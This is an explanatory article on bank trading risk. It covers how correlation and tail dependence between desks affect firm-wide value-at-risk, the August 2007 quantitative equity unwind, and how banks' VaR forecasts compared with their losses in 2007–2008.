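Whether the underlying link has changed matters much less to someone setting trading limits. Before the share market became more volatile, desks A and B had a combined VaR of √(25 + 100 + 2 × 0.5 × 5 × 10), or $13.2 million. Afterwards, their separate VaRs are $10 million and $13.2 million, their correlation is 0.76, and their combined VaR is $21.8 million. The formula has no term for the cause of the correlation, so the same two VaRs would also combine to $21.8 million if the correlation had risen to 0.76 because the traders had copied each other's positions.

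A bank that corrected the 0.76 back to 0.5 and used it in the formula with the new VaRs would get $20.2 million, which is too low. With crisis volatilities, the bank needs the correlation it would measure in a crisis, because the corrected figure applies to calm volatilities.

Why desks lose together matters for prediction. If a shared market has become more volatile, the bank could have calculated the effect beforehand from its desks' exposures, by assuming that market's volatility doubled. If the exposures have changed, or if many firms are selling the same assets, a calculation based on past exposures will be wrong.

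### A case where the copula made little difference

Rosenberg and Schuermann tested how much the choice of copula matters for a whole bank. When they replaced the Gaussian copula with a t copula with 5 degrees of freedom, VaR rose by only about 11% on average. Varying the assumed correlation between operational risk and the bank's other risks from zero to 0.8 changed VaR by 36%. Simply adding the VaRs for each risk overstated the total by 30 to 40%, a larger error than using the wrong copula.

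They also found that the square-root formula for combining VaRs is more accurate when the risks have tail dependence. This is plausible because the formula is exact when results jointly follow a Student t distribution, which has tail dependence.

But the 11% probably doesn't carry over to trading desks. Rosenberg and Schuermann combined market, credit and operational risk over one year, at 99.9% confidence. Credit risk made up about 58% of the sum of the three VaRs and market risk about 10%. When one risk dominates, it matters less whether the others cause losses at the same time. They also took the correlations from the middle of the range in earlier studies, rather than estimating them from joint losses.

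The copula matters more for a bank with 70 desks. Suppose each desk has a 99% VaR of $10 million, its results follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and the desks are uncorrelated. If the desks are independent, their fat tails largely average out, and the firm's 99.9% VaR is roughly $100 million. If their results jointly follow the t distribution, turbulent days hit all the desks at once, and the firm's 99.9% VaR is $160 million. At 99% confidence, the difference is between 10 and 15%, so a bank that looked only at correlations and its 99% VaR could easily miss the larger gap at 99.9%.

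### Estimating joint losses from desk results

A bank should start by calculating what its current positions would have made or lost on each past day. It should leave out fees and commissions, which Rosenberg and Schuermann believe make up most trading revenue, because steady income from clients can hide losses on positions.

For each pair of desks, the bank can then calculate what share of one desk's worst days were also among the other's worst. It should do this for the worst 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1% of days. The desks resemble the Gaussian column of the earlier table if this share keeps falling at more extreme cut-offs, and the t column if it levels off.

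The bank can also work out the correlation that its VaRs imply. Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, in *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, developed an estimate of this kind from measures of portfolio losses, to avoid the bias that comes from selecting volatile periods. For two desks, it amounts to solving the VaR formula for the correlation:

implied correlation = ( VaR²(both) − VaR²(A) − VaR²(B) ) / ( 2 × VaR(A) × VaR(B) )

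Suppose two desks each have a 95% VaR of $6 million, and their combined 95% VaR is $9 million. The implied correlation is (81 − 72)/72, or 0.13. If their 99% VaRs are $10 million each and $17 million combined, the implied correlation is 0.45. Under an elliptical distribution the two correlations would be the same, so the increase suggests that the desks are more closely linked on their worst days. Campbell and colleagues found a significant increase in correlation among extreme returns in international share markets.

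The bank can count the days on which the firm's total loss exceeded the sum of its desks' VaRs. *Diversification quotients based on VaR and ES* divides the frequency of such days by the probability used for VaR. If the desks' 99% VaRs add up to $60 million and the firm lost more than that on two days in 1,000, the quotient is 0.2% divided by 1%, or 0.2. The quotient would normally be 1 if the worst 1% of days were the same for every desk.

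All these estimates depend on very few days. Three years of daily results contain 750 days, and each desk should exceed its 99% VaR on seven or eight of them. The expected number of days on which two particular desks both do so is:

- 0.08 if the desks are independent
- 1.0 with a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5
- 2.1 with a t copula, 4 degrees of freedom and the same correlation

The number of joint exceedances will be too small to distinguish the two copulas reliably. Desks with the Gaussian copula would have two or more about a quarter of the time, while desks with the t copula would have none about 12% of the time. If the true chance that desk B exceeds its VaR when desk A does is 29%, an estimate from the seven or eight days when desk A exceeds its VaR has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the two copulas.

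A less extreme cut-off provides more days but a smaller difference to detect. The bank would need about 13 years of data at the 1% cut-off, and about eight years at 5%, for the gap between the copulas to reach two standard errors. These figures assume that bad days are independent. In practice they cluster, so the bank would need longer, and few desks keep the same business for that long.

Pooling data from many pairs of desks may add little information about the next crisis, because one bad week can account for most of the joint losses in every pair. The pooled data then mainly describe that week. Prices from earlier crises are more useful, as long as the bank applies them to its current positions.

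A record with no joint exceedances is only weak evidence that two desks will not lose together. If they have had none in 750 trading days, or about three years, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of one is about 3/750, or 0.4% a day. Since each desk exceeds its VaR on 1% of days, the data are consistent with a chance as high as 40% that desk B will have an extreme loss when desk A does. That range includes the t copula's 29%, so the record gives a bank no statistical reason to base its limits on the Gaussian figure of 13%.

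## Checking for positions shared with other firms: August 2007

Desks can also lose money together because other firms hold the same positions. If a large fund has to sell shares that two of a bank's desks also own, both desks lose money, even if their past results were uncorrelated. Something like this appears to have happened in the second week of August 2007 to funds and bank desks whose managers had good reason to think they were diversified.

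These funds and desks ran market-neutral quantitative equity strategies. In these strategies, a computer model ranks hundreds or thousands of shares by measures such as price relative to earnings. The fund buys the highest-ranked shares and sells short an equal value of the lowest-ranked ones, which means it borrows and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls by 5%, its gains on the shorted shares roughly cancel its losses on the shares it owns.

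Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, published the results of one such portfolio. From January 2005 to 7 August 2007, its daily returns had a standard deviation of 22.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so on a typical day it gained or lost about 0.2%. It had been very stable because it held hundreds of small positions, with no large bet on any country or industry.

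### A simulated strategy

Funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and shorts its winners. With N shares, the weight of each one is:

weight today = −(1/N) × ( the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday )

Suppose three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday. The strategy shorts the first, takes no position in the second and buys an equal amount of the third. The weights always sum to zero, so the shares it owns and the shares it has shorted are equal in value.

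This "contrarian" strategy makes money when yesterday's price moves reverse. They often do, because a large buyer or seller has pushed a price temporarily out of line. The strategy loses money when the moves continue, as they may if a fund spends several days selling a large portfolio. Khandani and Lo therefore used its losses as a sign of heavy selling by funds with similar positions.

Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Funds facing such a decline tended to borrow more to maintain their returns. Khandani and Lo calculate that by 2006 the strategy needed leverage of about 8:1 to earn what it had earned in 1998. At 8:1, a fund with $25 million of capital owns $100 million of shares and shorts another $100 million. Their basic returns assume leverage of 2:1, so they multiply those returns by four to get the returns at 8:1.

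| August 2007 | S&P 500 index of US shares | Contrarian strategy, 2:1 | Contrarian strategy, 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

### The week day by day

The same two researchers later examined about 805 million individual trades from July to September 2007 in *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*. They followed portfolios built on five measures that quantitative funds commonly use. Three compare a company's share price with its book value, earnings or cash flow, and two track momentum in its share price or earnings.

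They date the first wave of selling to Wednesday 1 August, between about 10:45 and 11:30am. Portfolios based on book value and earnings suddenly fell, while the other three gained a little, and then trading returned to normal. A second wave began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1pm. It was strongest among financial companies.

On Tuesday the selling continued, and the contrarian strategy lost 4.64% at 8:1 leverage even though the S&P 500 rose. On Wednesday a version of the strategy that traded every five minutes lost money in every group of shares that Khandani and Lo tested, whether they sorted companies by size, industry or the five measures. Thursday was just as bad, and the wider market fell too. Prices reversed sharply on Friday. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five portfolios were within 2% of their values on the previous Wednesday morning.

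A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost only 1.72% of its capital, but many funds could not or would not wait. With $100 million of capital and 8:1 leverage, a fund would have lost $27.4 million from Tuesday to Thursday. If it then halved its positions, it would have recovered $11.8 million on Friday instead of $23.7 million.

Daily results gave little warning. The contrarian strategy made money on 1 August and 6 August, the days on which Khandani and Lo later found the first two waves of selling. A bank that checked only its desks' end-of-day profits could easily have missed both waves.

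### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo suggest that someone rapidly closed out, or "unwound", at least one large market-neutral portfolio. They suspect a fund with several strategies, or a bank's own trading desk, that needed cash or wanted to cut risk after losses on mortgages and other credit. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed their prices up, so other portfolios with similar positions lost money on both sides. When their managers cut positions in response, they added to the losses.

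Several details fit this account. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so investors were not selling shares in general. Losses were largest among some groups of mid-sized companies. These funds probably traded those companies' shares most, since the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the largest companies' shares offered little profit. Bad news about the companies would not easily explain why prices reversed on Friday.

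Under this hypothesis, the funds could have lost money together even if nothing was wrong with their models. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. If one large fund closes these positions quickly, every other fund using the strategy loses money. The shared holdings are a common cause, meaning one event or weakness that makes several desks or funds fail together.

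Khandani and Lo compared August 2007 with August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses. The contrarian strategy gained 0.96% on the day of the default and 1.04% on the day the fund lost $550 million. Its largest daily loss in August and September 1998 was 1.62%, and it gained 6.59% the next day. The strategy was barely affected by the bond crisis of 1998, but the mortgage trouble of 2007 seems to have spread to it. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms ran both credit and share-trading strategies, more money was in market-neutral share trading, and funds were using more leverage.

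Their evidence from hedge-fund indexes is more mixed. They compared the absolute correlations among 13 indexes, one for each type of fund, in 1994–2000 and 2001–2007. By their figures, 53 of the 78 pairs became more closely correlated if the earlier period excludes August 1998, but only 31 did if it includes that month. Either way, the index for multi-strategy funds became more correlated with 11 of the other 12. Its correlation with the emerging-market index, for example, rose from 7% to 52%. This supports the idea that multi-strategy funds could carry losses from one market to another, although lower share-price volatility accounts for part of the increase in their correlation with share-trading funds.

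Khandani and Lo warn in both studies that their evidence is indirect. They had no access to the funds' trading records, and their simulated strategies are much simpler than real ones. They cannot tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to. Several managers may have prudently reduced their leverage at the same time, without realising how many others held the same shares. In 2007 Khandani and Lo thought some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By the second study they doubted that even those directly involved had fully understood it.

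### A correlation that rose from 18% to 84%

Kane and Enos's portfolio lost about 4% on Wednesday 8 August and another 4% on Thursday. Each loss was more than 17 times the portfolio's previous daily standard deviation.

They also compared the portfolio with a simulated short-term strategy that bought large companies whose shares had fallen most over three days and shorted those that had risen most. The two kinds of strategy hold shares for different lengths of time, and for at least a decade managers had relied on their results being largely unrelated. The correlation between them was 18% from January to July 2007 and 84% from 1 to 15 August.

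The second figure rests on eleven trading days, four of them extreme. Even if the days were independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 96%. Kane and Enos call their simulation very rough. Higher volatility alone would also have raised the measured correlation. Still, both strategies lost money on 8 and 9 August and recovered on the next two trading days, so a bank running both would have lost on both at the same time.

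The table shows how such a change affects a firm's VaR if each strategy has a VaR of $10 million. The row for ten strategies assumes that every pair behaves like the one Kane and Enos studied.

| Number of strategies | Firm's VaR at correlation 0.18 | Firm's VaR at correlation 0.84 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15.4m | $19.2m | 25% |
| 10 | $51.2m | $92.5m | 81% |

With ten strategies, the reduction in VaR from diversification shrinks from $48.8 million to $7.5 million. But the size of the individual losses was a bigger problem. A normal distribution with the standard deviation of 22.8 basis points gives the portfolio a 99% VaR of about 0.53%, so a 4% loss was 7.5 times VaR. A desk with such a portfolio and a VaR of $10 million would have lost $75 million on each of the two days. Ten such desks would have lost their bank $750 million a day, compared with its calculated firm-wide VaR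 of $51 million.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

On 13 August, Goldman Sachs announced that it and outside investors were putting $3 billion into one of its funds, as Euromoney's *Monday August 13* recounts. David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often large daily losses would occur if returns were normally distributed. A loss of five standard deviations or more would occur about once in 13,900 years, and a loss of 25 standard deviations or more about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Commentators at the time had estimated 100,000 years for the 25-standard-deviation loss.

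Since the losses happened, these odds are a reason to reject the model that produced them. Under a fat-tailed distribution such as Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 2,000 years, and with 3 degrees of freedom about once in 300. Dowd and colleagues therefore go too far in dismissing the defence that real returns have fat tails, on the grounds that making the event 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely would still leave it practically impossible. The calculated frequency depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail, which is hard to estimate from a few calm years of data.

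The number of standard deviations depends on the data used to estimate the standard deviation. When Kane and Enos added the six trading days ending 15 August to their data, the standard deviation rose from 22.8 to 33.9 basis points, so the same 4% loss went from 17.5 standard deviations to 11.8.

Khandani and Lo conclude that either returns had extremely fat tails or volatility occasionally jumped. They also point out that when a strategy is popular enough for its own liquidation to move prices, its risk depends on who else is using it. A different distribution would not solve this problem, because past returns do not include the effect of a mass sale that has not happened yet.

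Viniar said the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be". But when the Swiss franc moved sharply in January 2015, his successor described the move as something like a "20-plus standard deviation move", according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*.

### Measuring overlap and the time needed to sell

Two portfolios can share half their positions and still have uncorrelated returns. Suppose shares X and Y are equally volatile and uncorrelated. Desk A owns $100 million of each. Desk B owns $100 million of X and has shorted $100 million of Y. When X moves, the desks gain or lose together, and when Y moves, one gains what the other loses, so the correlation between their returns is zero. If another fund then quickly sells its holding of X and the price falls by 10%, each desk loses $10 million.

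A bank can find this overlap by comparing positions instead of returns. For each pair of desks, it can add the value of the shares both own and the shares both have shorted, counting the smaller position each time, and divide the total by the size of the smaller portfolio. Desks A and B have an overlap of 50% on this measure. The bank should do the same with groups of shares that score highly on the same characteristics, because funds often sell a whole group at once.

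A bank also needs to know how long it would take to sell its positions. Suppose its desks own 3 million shares of a company that trades 2 million shares a day, and the bank thinks all sellers combined can sell about 10% of that volume without moving the price much. The bank would need 15 days to sell if it were the only seller. If other funds own another 27 million shares and want to sell too, the whole group would need 150 days.

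Some evidence suggests that shared positions matter more than ordinary measures of risk. After the August losses, Kostin, a Goldman Sachs analyst, divided quantitative funds' total holding of each share by its average daily trading volume. According to press reports copied to the Elite Trader forum, this ratio explained poor performance better than the share's volatility or the company's size did. The study covered $204 billion of the funds' shareholdings.

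However, high trading volume does not always mean that shares are easy to sell. In their second study, Khandani and Lo estimated that a $5,000 trade on 26 July 2007 moved prices as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July, even though volume on the New York Stock Exchange reached record levels in late July and August. A bank that estimates selling times from normal volume should therefore also test those estimates against a market in which each sale moves prices much further.

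### What a bank can see of other firms' positions

A bank can compare its own desks' positions every day, but it sees only part of what other firms hold. In the United States, large investment managers disclose their holdings of listed shares each quarter, up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and those filings leave out short positions. A fund can replace its whole portfolio several times between filings.

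A bank with a prime brokerage, the business that lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, can see how its clients' positions are changing, as Mandl notes of Goldman Sachs. But a fund may use several prime brokers, and confidentiality rules restrict what the bank's traders may learn about these clients.

Khandani and Lo also used public trading data to measure how much of the daily variation in trading activity between companies their five measures could explain. If funds that use these measures are all selling, the shares that rank very high or very low on them should trade unusually heavily. On a five-day average, the figure never exceeded 5% in the first half of 2007, but it rose above 10% in early August. A bank could run this test every evening, but it would have to choose a threshold in advance, and one crisis is not enough to show how many false alarms there would be.

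Before August 2007, some managers knew that crowding was a danger but had not measured it well. Robert Litterman, then at Goldman Sachs, recalls in *Robert Litterman: lessons from the quant quake* that quantitative funds were already worried in July about how many investors had made similar bets. Many of these funds started to shrink their portfolios, which was sensible for each fund but dangerous if they all did it at once. Kane and Enos argue that if every quantitative manager cuts positions by just 10%, all of them suffer heavy losses.

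The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007) reprinted part of Goldman's report on the episode, in which the bank admitted that too many managers were using the same measures to choose shares. Goldman called for better ways to gauge how popular those measures were, and said it would rely more on measures it had developed itself. An anonymous hedge-fund manager replied in the same article that every rival would be looking for unique measures too, and might well find the same ones.

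### Crowded selling in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative share-trading funds lost money more slowly in the summer of 2025. They lost 4.2% between June and late July, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble*. MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, found unusual correlations between the returns on several common measures, including momentum and profitability, and thought it plausible that funds were unwinding crowded positions. Funds recovered about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, according to Morgan Stanley data in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). A steady run of small losses like this could do considerable damage without any day's loss exceeding a desk's daily VaR.

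Quantitative funds lost 3.7 standard deviations in one day in October 2026, according to a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that used data from Goldman's prime brokerage (Xu Chao, 2026). Under a normal distribution, a loss that large should happen about once in 37 years, but the funds had already had a worse day that August. During the October sell-off, shares that many hedge funds owned fell while shares that many had shorted rose, which is what happens when funds close both sides of the same trades.

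Marco Laicini, of Goldman's prime brokerage, said that hedge funds had experienced three "once in five years" events in ten months, and that their VaR models were systematically underestimating extreme risk. If such events were independent and came once every five years on average, the chance of three or more in ten months would be about one in 1,500.

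## Comparing banks' risk forecasts with their losses in 2007, 2008 and since

Each evening a bank calculates the VaR of its closing positions, and the next evening it compares that figure with the day's profit or loss and records any exception.

Regulators use the number of exceptions to set capital requirements. Under international rules in force since January 1998, as Jorion explains, a bank's capital for market risk depends on its average VaR over the past 60 trading days, multiplied by at least three. The bank can have up to four exceptions in a year without penalty. With more than four, the multiplier rises, reaching four at ten or more exceptions.

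These counts usually cover a bank's trading as a whole. Too many exceptions show that the firm-wide VaR was too low, but they don't show why. Desks may have lost money together more often than expected, in which case the diversification credit was too large. Markets may have become more volatile, which calls for a VaR that adjusts faster. Or the bank may have held positions that its VaR hardly counted, in which case neither a smaller diversification credit nor a faster-adjusting VaR would have helped much.

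### Few exceptions before the crisis

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained confidential daily figures from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. At 99% confidence, the banks should have had about 36 exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) between them. They had only 16, 14 of them between August and October 1998, around the time of Russia's default. Exceptions occurred on 3.6% of days in those three months and on 0.06% of days in the rest of the period.

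The exceptions were rare but large. One bank's VaR averaged 1.7 standard deviations of its daily results, and its losses on its three exception days exceeded VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations. At that ratio, a bank with a VaR of $10 million would lose about $44 million on such a day.

Part of the apparent caution came from fees, which banks included in their daily results but not in their VaR. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the exception rate rose to about 1%. Jorion cites a study of thirteen German banks, whose regulator compares VaR with what the previous day's positions would have earned if the bank had left them unchanged. The German banks' VaRs were on average 4% below the loss they were meant to estimate, while the six US banks' VaRs were about 70% above it.

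Another possible explanation is that banks underestimated how much diversification reduced their risk. Several of the most cautious banks in Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample simply added up the VaRs of separate portfolios, such as currencies and interest rates. But Perignon and Smith (2010), in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk*, found no sign that large US banks systematically understated the effect of diversification. The banks' deductions for diversification were very close to Perignon and Smith's estimates, and quite often larger. The VaRs of the separate risk categories must therefore have been too high.

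This matters because the cushion in the separate VaRs may disappear just when the diversification credit fails. Suppose a bank has four uncorrelated businesses, each with a true VaR of $10 million, but reports $15 million for each. Its reported total is then $30 million, compared with a true total of $20 million. If volatility rises by half, the true total reaches $30 million, leaving no cushion. If the correlation between the businesses also rises to 0.5, the true total is about $47 million.

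### What changed in June 2007

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaRs were roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. From June 2007, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%, or about 12 and 25 times a year.

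Over the two periods together, only one bank's exception rate differed significantly from 1%. Almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, but a risk manager who looked only at the long-run average could have concluded that the other banks' forecasts were about right.

VaR rose after June 2007, but over months rather than days. At the three better-performing banks, average VaR more than doubled from its earlier level but was only 40 to 70% of the loss that each bank exceeded on 1% of days. At the other two, it was no more than 30% of that loss. The banks used between one and five years of past market data, about three on average. With three years of data, the seventh or eighth worst day determines the 99% VaR, so VaR doesn't fully reflect crisis-sized losses until the data include about seven or eight days of them. The banks also took about a month, on average, to add new data.

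O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' forecasts with those of a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility every day and gives more weight to recent results. The model used only each bank's total profit or loss. At the three better-performing banks, it produced slightly fewer exceptions than the banks' own VaRs, and those exceptions showed little clustering. But the model's VaRs still averaged only about two-thirds of the loss exceeded on 1% of days. The model also cannot show whether a bank's results became more volatile because each desk's results did or because the desks' results began to move together.

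### Two to sixteen exceptions in one quarter

Supervisors from five countries questioned eleven of the largest banks and securities firms in November 2007. They published their findings in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The firms each reported between two and sixteen exceptions, or days when losses exceeded VaR, for the third quarter of 2007. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so sixteen exceptions would be about one day in four, whereas a 99% VaR should produce an average of 0.6 exceptions per quarter.

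The supervisors attributed most of the exceptions to market volatility and asset price correlations that were much higher than past data implied. When firms recalculated VaR with new market data, most got figures 30 to 80% higher than with data from calmer periods. Across all firms, the increase ranged from about 10% to at least 200%.

An error of this size is enough to explain the number of exceptions. The table shows how many exceptions a firm should expect in a quarter if its results are normally distributed and its true VaR is higher than its forecast. The last column uses the earlier example of ten equal desks with a correlation of 0.1, and gives the correlation that would produce the whole increase in VaR if volatility did not change.

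| True VaR compared with forecast | Expected exceptions in 63 days | Correlation that would explain it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 30% higher | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 80% higher | 6.2 | 0.57 |
| 200% higher | 13.8 | Impossible |

For most firms, then, either higher correlation or higher volatility alone could in principle have caused the whole increase in VaR, and a firm's total VaR doesn't distinguish between them. At the top of the range, volatility must have risen too, because even perfect correlation would raise the ten-desk bank's VaR by only 129%.

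Some exceptions came from late revaluations rather than that day's market moves. When a security stopped trading, a firm might keep using an old price for weeks and then switch to a model that gave a much lower value. All the accumulated loss would appear on the day of the switch. If several desks revalued their holdings on the same day, their results would look correlated even if the losses had happened at different times.

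Timing can also hide correlation. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the correlations between banks' daily results were mostly below 0.2, even in the autumn of 1998, but that the correlations between five-day results were about twice as high. A shock may reach different markets on different days, and traders have some discretion over when they report losses on securities that rarely trade. Timing could also hide correlation between a bank's desks, so the bank should compare their results over a week as well as a day.

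### JPMorgan's diversification line

Many banks' annual reports break VaR down by type of risk and then subtract an amount for diversification. The table below comes from JPMorgan Chase's *2008 Annual Report* and covers its investment bank's trading at 99% confidence. The last two rows are calculated from the others, using the formula for combining VaRs.

| $ million | Average, 2007 | Average, 2008 | End of 2007 | End of 2008 |
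|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed income | 80 | 181 | 106 | 253 |
| Foreign exchange | 23 | 34 | 22 | 70 |
| Equities | 48 | 57 | 27 | 69 |
| Commodities and other | 33 | 32 | 27 | 26 |
| Sum | 184 | 304 | 182 | 418 |
| Diversification | −77 | −108 | −82 | −152 |
| Trading VaR | 107 | 196 | 100 | 266 |
| Share deducted | 42% | 36% | 45% | 36% |
| Implied average correlation | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.04 |

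The average deduction for diversification grew in dollars from 2007 to 2008, which JPMorgan attributed to its takeover of the investment bank Bear Stearns, but it shrank from 42% to 36% as a share of the sum. The share shrank because fixed income grew from 43% of the sum to 60%, and a portfolio dominated by one risk has less to gain from diversification. Rising correlation was not the cause, since the implied correlation fell slightly.

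If the implied correlation had stayed at its 2007 average, the average VaR for 2008 would have been $202 million instead of $196 million. Correlation made a slightly larger difference at year-end. With the correlation of December 2007, VaR at the end of 2008 would have been about $242 million instead of $266 million. On either measure, most of the increase in VaR came from the separate risks, especially fixed income.

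The implied correlation was about zero in 2008, which is strange because so many markets fell together. One reason may be that JPMorgan calculated VaR from the previous twelve months of prices, so the worst weeks of the autumn entered the data late.

Hedges may be another reason. JPMorgan's trading VaR excluded loans that the bank intended to sell but included the hedges on those loans. Suppose the bank shorts an index of corporate debt to protect $1 billion of loans. In a crisis, the gain on the short position offsets the loss on the loans. But because the VaR leaves out the loans, the same gain appears to offset losses on shares, which makes the bank seem more diversified than it is.

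The table also doesn't show diversification within each row. Government-bond and corporate-bond desks both fall under fixed income, so if they start losing money together, the fixed-income VaR rises and the diversification line may not change. To set desk limits, a bank needs the same table with a row for each desk.

JPMorgan made further deductions for diversification when it combined trading with other risks. In 2008 it introduced a broader measure of VaR, at 95% confidence. At the end of that year, the separate VaRs for trading, credit, consumer lending and corporate risk management summed to $585 million. Four successive deductions reduced this by 51%, to $286 million. The first deduction, for trading, was only 38%.

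JPMorgan's exceptions fell from eight in 2007 to three in 2008, close to the two or three it expected. This is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it seems, because the investment bank's VaR had nearly doubled, partly because it included hedges but not the positions they hedged. The investment bank lost money on 97 of 262 days in 2008. The daily results also included commissions and underwriting fees and excluded gains and losses on loans held for sale.

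### Positions that VaR hardly counted

The largest losses of 2007 came mainly from securities linked to US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Banks packaged bonds backed by these mortgages into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO divides the income from a pool of bonds into layers, and the lowest layers absorb the first losses. The top layer, called "super-senior", loses money only after all the others have been wiped out. Banks often kept that layer because they thought it was almost risk-free.

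At firms active in the subprime CDO business, write-downs on super-senior layers made up most of the losses in the second half of 2007, according to the Senior Supervisors Group. Some firms had continued to value these layers at or close to face value even as the mortgages deteriorated. A position whose recorded price hardly changes adds almost nothing to VaR.

Other firms had no long price history for super-senior CDOs, so they used the history of corporate bonds with the same top credit rating. If a desk held $5 billion of the CDOs and the bond data had a daily standard deviation of 0.02%, the position's 99% VaR would be $2.3 million. If the CDOs' price then fell by 20%, the desk would lose $1 billion, more than 400 times VaR.

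The corporate bonds were a poor substitute for CDOs because their risk came more from problems at individual companies, while CDOs were more sensitive to problems that affected many borrowers at once. The risk of a super-senior layer also grew as mortgages defaulted and losses used up the layers below it, so small early losses were little guide to how fast the price could fall later.

VaR could also miss risk in positions that firms considered hedged. Several firms assigned zero net risk to a corporate bond combined with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the bond's issuer defaults. They assumed the two prices would keep their historical relationship. A sizeable position could therefore use almost none of a desk's VaR limit. The supervisors did not find that this mistaken assumption had caused large losses by the end of 2007.

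A smaller diversification credit would not have protected the bank in these cases. The desk with $5 billion of CDOs could lose $1 billion on a day when every other desk broke even, and halving its VaR limit would have made no difference if the position barely counted towards that limit. Limits on the gross size of positions would have been more useful, because they do not depend on estimates of volatility or correlation. Several firms told the supervisors that simple size limits helped to reveal concentrations.

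Some of the better-performing firms tested their valuations by making the trading desk sell part of a position, which gave them a real price for valuing the rest. A few had used their own models to value super-senior CDOs before the third quarter of 2007, early enough to consider selling the CDOs or buying protection on them.

By 2009 many firms acknowledged that they should have charged their trading businesses more for funding assets that were hard to sell. Higher charges would have kept them from holding so many of the illiquid assets that led to large losses, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009).

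### How much correlation explains

Correlation probably contributed to the exceptions of 2007 but was not the main source of the largest losses. Most exceptions came from higher volatility and correlation, while firms that held subprime CDOs lost most of their money on positions that had hardly counted toward VaR. The main cause of the exceptions can differ from the main cause of the largest losses because a loss that exceeds VaR by $1 billion counts as one exception, just like a loss that exceeds it by $1 million.

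The categories also overlap. Several firms discovered that their combined exposure to subprime mortgages was larger than they had realised. A bank might structure CDOs in one business, hold mortgage bonds in another and, in a third, promise to support an investment fund that held similar assets. Each was a concentrated position, and the mortgages were a common cause of losses in all three.

Hedging sometimes added another common cause of losses. At firms that left hedging to individual businesses, different traders relied on the same hedges without coordinating. Many other firms were hedging with the same few credit indices, and their demand pushed the prices of the hedges further from those of the assets they were supposed to protect. Some firms that hedged late lost money on both the hedges and the assets.

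The published evidence does not show how much of the increase in exceptions came from volatility and how much from desks losing money at the same time. The supervisors mention correlations between asset prices, which may differ from those between desks' results, and most firms blamed the sharp rise in volatility. O'Brien and Szerszen's data contain only bank-wide results. JPMorgan's figures suggest that correlation between broad types of risk had little effect on its reported VaR, but they come from one bank's model rather than its losses.

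A bank with its own desk results can separate the effect of higher volatility at each desk from the effect of higher correlation between desks. Suppose the ten equal desks have a correlation of 0.1 when the forecast is made, and in the following quarter each desk's results are 1.5 times as volatile as forecast, while the firm's total is 2.33 times as volatile. Higher volatility at the desks accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.55 (2.33/1.5) comes from the desks moving together more closely, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. Before doing this calculation, the bank should exclude write-downs on positions outside VaR and spread delayed revaluations over the period in which the losses built up. Otherwise, a single $300 million write-down could dominate the result.

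The bank should also count the days when it had a bank-wide exception but none of its desks had one. On those days, its loss depended most clearly on the diversification credit, and it cannot identify them from bank-wide data alone.

Later data suggest that trading desks in supposedly different businesses can share an exposure. Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2019), in *Banks as Regulated Traders*, studied the trading profits of US banks from 2013 to 2017. At first, profits were sensitive to share prices on equity desks and on desks trading other main asset classes, including fixed income. This sensitivity disappeared after regulators finalised the Volcker Rule, which bans banks with insured deposits from trading purely for their own profit.

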